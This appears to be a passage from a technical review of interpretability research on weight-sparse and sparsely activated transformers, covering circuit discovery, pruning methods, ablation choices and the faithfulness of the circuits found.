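The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses the detector to set where it attends and the type signal to set what it copies. Suppose the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the type signal is +1 for a double mark. The head then attends mostly to the opening mark and copies a positive value to the end of the text, which raises the logit of the double closing mark. If the string opened with a single mark, the head copies a negative value, and the single closing mark gets the higher logit.

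The four central components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the description covers only what they do in this task. A later paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, looks beyond single tasks by examining individual weights over the whole training distribution.

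A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. A nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, below the 0.1 of a flat list after 10 tokens. The mechanism should therefore fail on long nested lists.

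Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model failed on long lists, and that its failures tracked the strength of the averaged signal. They could also make it fail by putting a comment with an unmatched bracket before a flat list. These tests come close to what Shi and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, because the circuit predicted behaviour on inputs it wasn't fitted to. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the failure alone doesn't single out this circuit. The match between the failures and the internal signal is more specific evidence.

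Gao and colleagues had to tidy both circuits somewhat by hand. They interpreted three circuits in total, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, removing unnecessary nodes that the algorithm had left in. In the bracket circuit, they also removed a layer that amplified an existing signal, then rescaled that signal to compensate, so the published diagram is simpler than the mechanism in the model.

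### The cost in capability

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and waste most of their capacity when the nonzero numbers are scattered. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

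They report how three changes affect the balance between capability and circuit size:

| Change | Loss on training data | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

Increasing width improves both at once, which is encouraging. But it remains difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. The last row also suggests that some of the simplicity comes from limited training.

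Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one to explain existing models, using "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. The effect was weaker on a second task. These preliminary results show that the dense model uses the translated direction, but not that it runs the same circuit as the sparse model.

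### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. The test swaps values between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. It has two conditions:

1. If the explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, they must be interchangeable. Suppose a node that signals "double quotation mark" has a value of 0.8 in one prompt and 1.3 in another. Exchanging these values should not affect performance.
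2. If the explanation calls a node irrelevant, the circuit must still work when that node takes its value from any other text in the training data.

They tested the first condition by restricting every node in a circuit to two values, "low" and "high". The circuits still worked on some tasks but not on others. Part of the failure may be harmless, since a node that tracks bracket depth can have three meaningful values.

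In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Suppose a circuit works only while some excluded node stays below 1, and that node is 0 on 90% of texts and 5 on the rest. The circuit passes under mean ablation because the node's average is 0.5, but it fails a tenth of the time with random values. Li and Janson object that random values can mislead later layers, but that doesn't excuse the failure here, because no value of the node could mislead later layers if the node were irrelevant.

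Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable compromise. Unfamiliar averages should harm a circuit more often than help it, so they are unlikely to make circuits look too small. They also prefer averages to counterfactual values because counterfactual values miss whatever the two prompts share, as in Miller and colleagues' compiled network. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a search with counterfactual values misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

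### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether pruning can find circuits that work but misrepresent the model. He trained two-layer models on short stories and used nearly the same pruning method as the original study, but with zero ablation, because it usually gave smaller circuits. His replication mostly succeeded. Even when circuit size was measured in nodes, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third task. The circuits also looked interpretable.

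Drori then found four problems, the first of which came from a nonsense task. Given "when rita went to the woods,", the model should continue with "she". Drori instead asked for a circuit that outputs "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The nonsense circuit was larger than the one for the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes, but the difference was too small to show that the task was nonsense.

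The second was a missing attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit has no nodes to compute where that head should attend, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the values it keeps are close to zero everywhere except at the name, so their average still indicates the gender. Uniform attention would not work in the full model, which passes many other values through the same head.

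Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. In the pruned circuit for telling questions from statements, one node was negative on questions and near zero otherwise. In the full model, its activity at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node responded to female names in a pruned circuit and to male names in the full model. In both cases, a label based on the pruned circuit would be wrong about the full model.

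Finally, many circuits generalised differently from the model. In a simplified version of IOI, "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, which the second rule can't explain. Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 circuits reached the target loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule.

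### Amplified signals

One cause of these failures may be normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 2, and the stream's size is 20. After division, the signal is 0.1. A circuit that keeps two of the nodes writes only 0.2, a tenth as much, but if ablation has shrunk the stream's size to 1, the signal after division is 0.2, twice that of the full network.

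This makes a distributed mechanism look sparse. When Drori held the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. This only partly solved the problem. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the wider of two models generalised better than before, but those from the narrower one generalised worse.

Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning algorithm, not in weight-sparse training itself. He suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10.

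Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and checked the circuits they interpreted against the full model, so their quotation-mark and bracket circuits are better supported than Drori's examples. The 16-fold average is less well supported, since it covers 20 tasks and they interpreted circuits for only three. Their procedure also uses 256 pruning runs per task and model to find settings that produce small circuits. It then rescales each circuit's final logits, which is another way to compensate for a weak signal.

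Replies to Drori's post mostly supported the concern. One reader reported that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits than zero ablation in their experiments, the opposite of Drori's result, but praised the evidence that nodes change roles. Another had seen similar failures when pruning graphs from a different method, and attributed them to cancellation, because a search over a large graph can choose to ablate important nodes whose effects offset one another.

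That reader proposes to fix this by letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to ablate. In the earlier example, where two paths contribute +2 and −2, the adversary would expose the omission by ablating only one of them. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise, it could exploit noise in particular inputs to break even a correct circuit. The test would still accept a circuit that includes only half of an OR gate.

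### Removing weights after training

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so removing weights from an existing model would be a convenient alternative. Zhang (2026) tried this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* with vision transformers that classify ImageNet photographs. The main method was to remove the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activity, then train the remaining weights further to recover accuracy.

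Zhang designed the search for class circuits to account for Drori's objections. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, and normalisation could not amplify a signal more than it did in the full model. Zhang also compared circuits only when they agreed equally well with their models, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

The circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights than those in the dense model when 70% of the weights were removed, and about 9 times fewer when 90% were removed. Removing weights at random would shrink a fixed circuit by factors of 3.3 and 10, so a simpler mechanism isn't needed to explain these reductions. The circuits were slightly larger when measured in nodes, taking up between 15.6% and 15.9% of the nodes in the pruned models, compared with 15.0%, or about 11,000, in the dense model.

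The sparse networks also scored no better than the dense model on other measures of interpretability. In the table, selectivity measures how well a unit separates images of one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The last row evaluates maps that rank pixels by their importance to a prediction. The score is how much more the model's confidence drops when pixels are deleted in the map's order than in random order. Higher is better in every row.

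| Measure | Dense | Trained further, no weights removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron selectivity | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Learned-feature selectivity | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | Not compared |
| Advantage of pixel maps over random order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The second column is a control. Further training alone lowered neuron selectivity more than the full procedure did, so without this control the loss would have appeared to come from sparsity.

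In a separate experiment, Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without further training, then restored only the removed weights inside one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. The circuits evidently contain much of what each class depends on, but they are still far too large for a person to read.

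Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around sparsity, whereas pruning after training only removes parts of an existing computation. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this. The result also shows why edge counts for weight-sparse language models need to be reported with node counts. Drori's replication includes a node count, but it relies on zero ablation and unrestricted normalisation, both of which he later came to distrust.

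### Cutting attention links

Removing weights is not the only change one can make to an existing model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave every attention head a set of gates, one for each pair of token positions. A gate is either open or closed, and position i can take information from position j only if it is open. The probability that it opens is

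p(i, j) = σ(q(i) · k(j))

where q(i) and k(j) are the head's usual query and key vectors and σ squeezes their product into the range from 0 to 1. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the model's prediction loss stays below a target. While the loss is under the target, training puts more pressure on closing gates, and when it rises above, training shifts back towards accuracy.

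OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so the average head received information at no more than about one position in seven.

Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and links by patching them one at a time and kept the top ones until they explained 90% of the logit difference. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61.

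The reduction in links is partly automatic, as with Zhang's weights, because the sparse models already had over 200 times fewer active links. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism, though a head whose gates are all closed also drops out automatically. Draye and colleagues did not ablate the circuits to check whether they were complete, and ranking components one at a time can miss redundant ones.

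Sparse attention also makes it easier to identify which heads carry the effect of one feature on another, which attribution graphs don't show. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the effect from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads per edge to account for 90% of the effect.

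These explanations describe the modified model, and models with similar predictions can have different mechanisms. In Draye and colleagues' example of two-digit addition, a small ordinary transformer and a sparse one both added correctly, but the ordinary one spread information over all the positions, while the sparse one attended to the matching digits and then to the carry when needed.

### Eight active neurons at a time

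In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only the eight most active at each token position can pass on a value. A language model that read descriptions of these neurons predicted when they would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

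This gives researchers a language model with known units, which they can use to check other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one layer, with the right number of features and the right number active. The average cosine similarity between its features and the directions in which the true neurons write was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder reached 0.46.

They also compressed the layer into an ordinary dense one with 1,024 neurons. Judging by which neurons were active together, most of the activity linked to one sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron was linked to about 150 sparse ones. A signal that uses one node in the sparse layer may therefore use around 20 in the dense copy, each of which also carries many other signals.

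To find the circuit for a single prompt, they ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the next token, then added them by beam search until the circuit had up to 50. They describe this size limit but not the beam width, so it is unclear how many partial circuits competed at each step. They set excluded neurons to zero and scored each circuit by

F = P(circuit) / P(full model)  and  C = P(circuit ablated) / P(full model)

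where P is the probability of the full model's predicted token. F is the faithfulness score and C the completeness score.

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave the answer "eat" with an F of 0.96 and a C of 0.20. Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached an F of 0.95 within the limit, with a median of 12 neurons. Ablating 11 random neurons changed almost nothing. As in Arora and colleagues' work, these counts exclude attention heads.

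The circuits often became faithful before they became complete. When the 15 circuits first reached an F of 0.95, six still had a C above 0.2. In the most extreme case, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the original probability. Removing an expanded circuit of 20 neurons still left 63%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways, which would mean that sparse activity doesn't prevent a network from having several faithful circuits.

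Their use of probabilities means that separate contributions that simply add up could produce the same pattern as redundant pathways. The full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, which would require a logit difference of about 6.9 if there were only two candidates. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.0, less than half of that, would already have an F of 0.95. Removing a circuit that contributes 4.7 would leave 2.2, which still gives a probability of 90%. Scoring these circuits by logit difference would help to distinguish additive contributions from redundant pathways.
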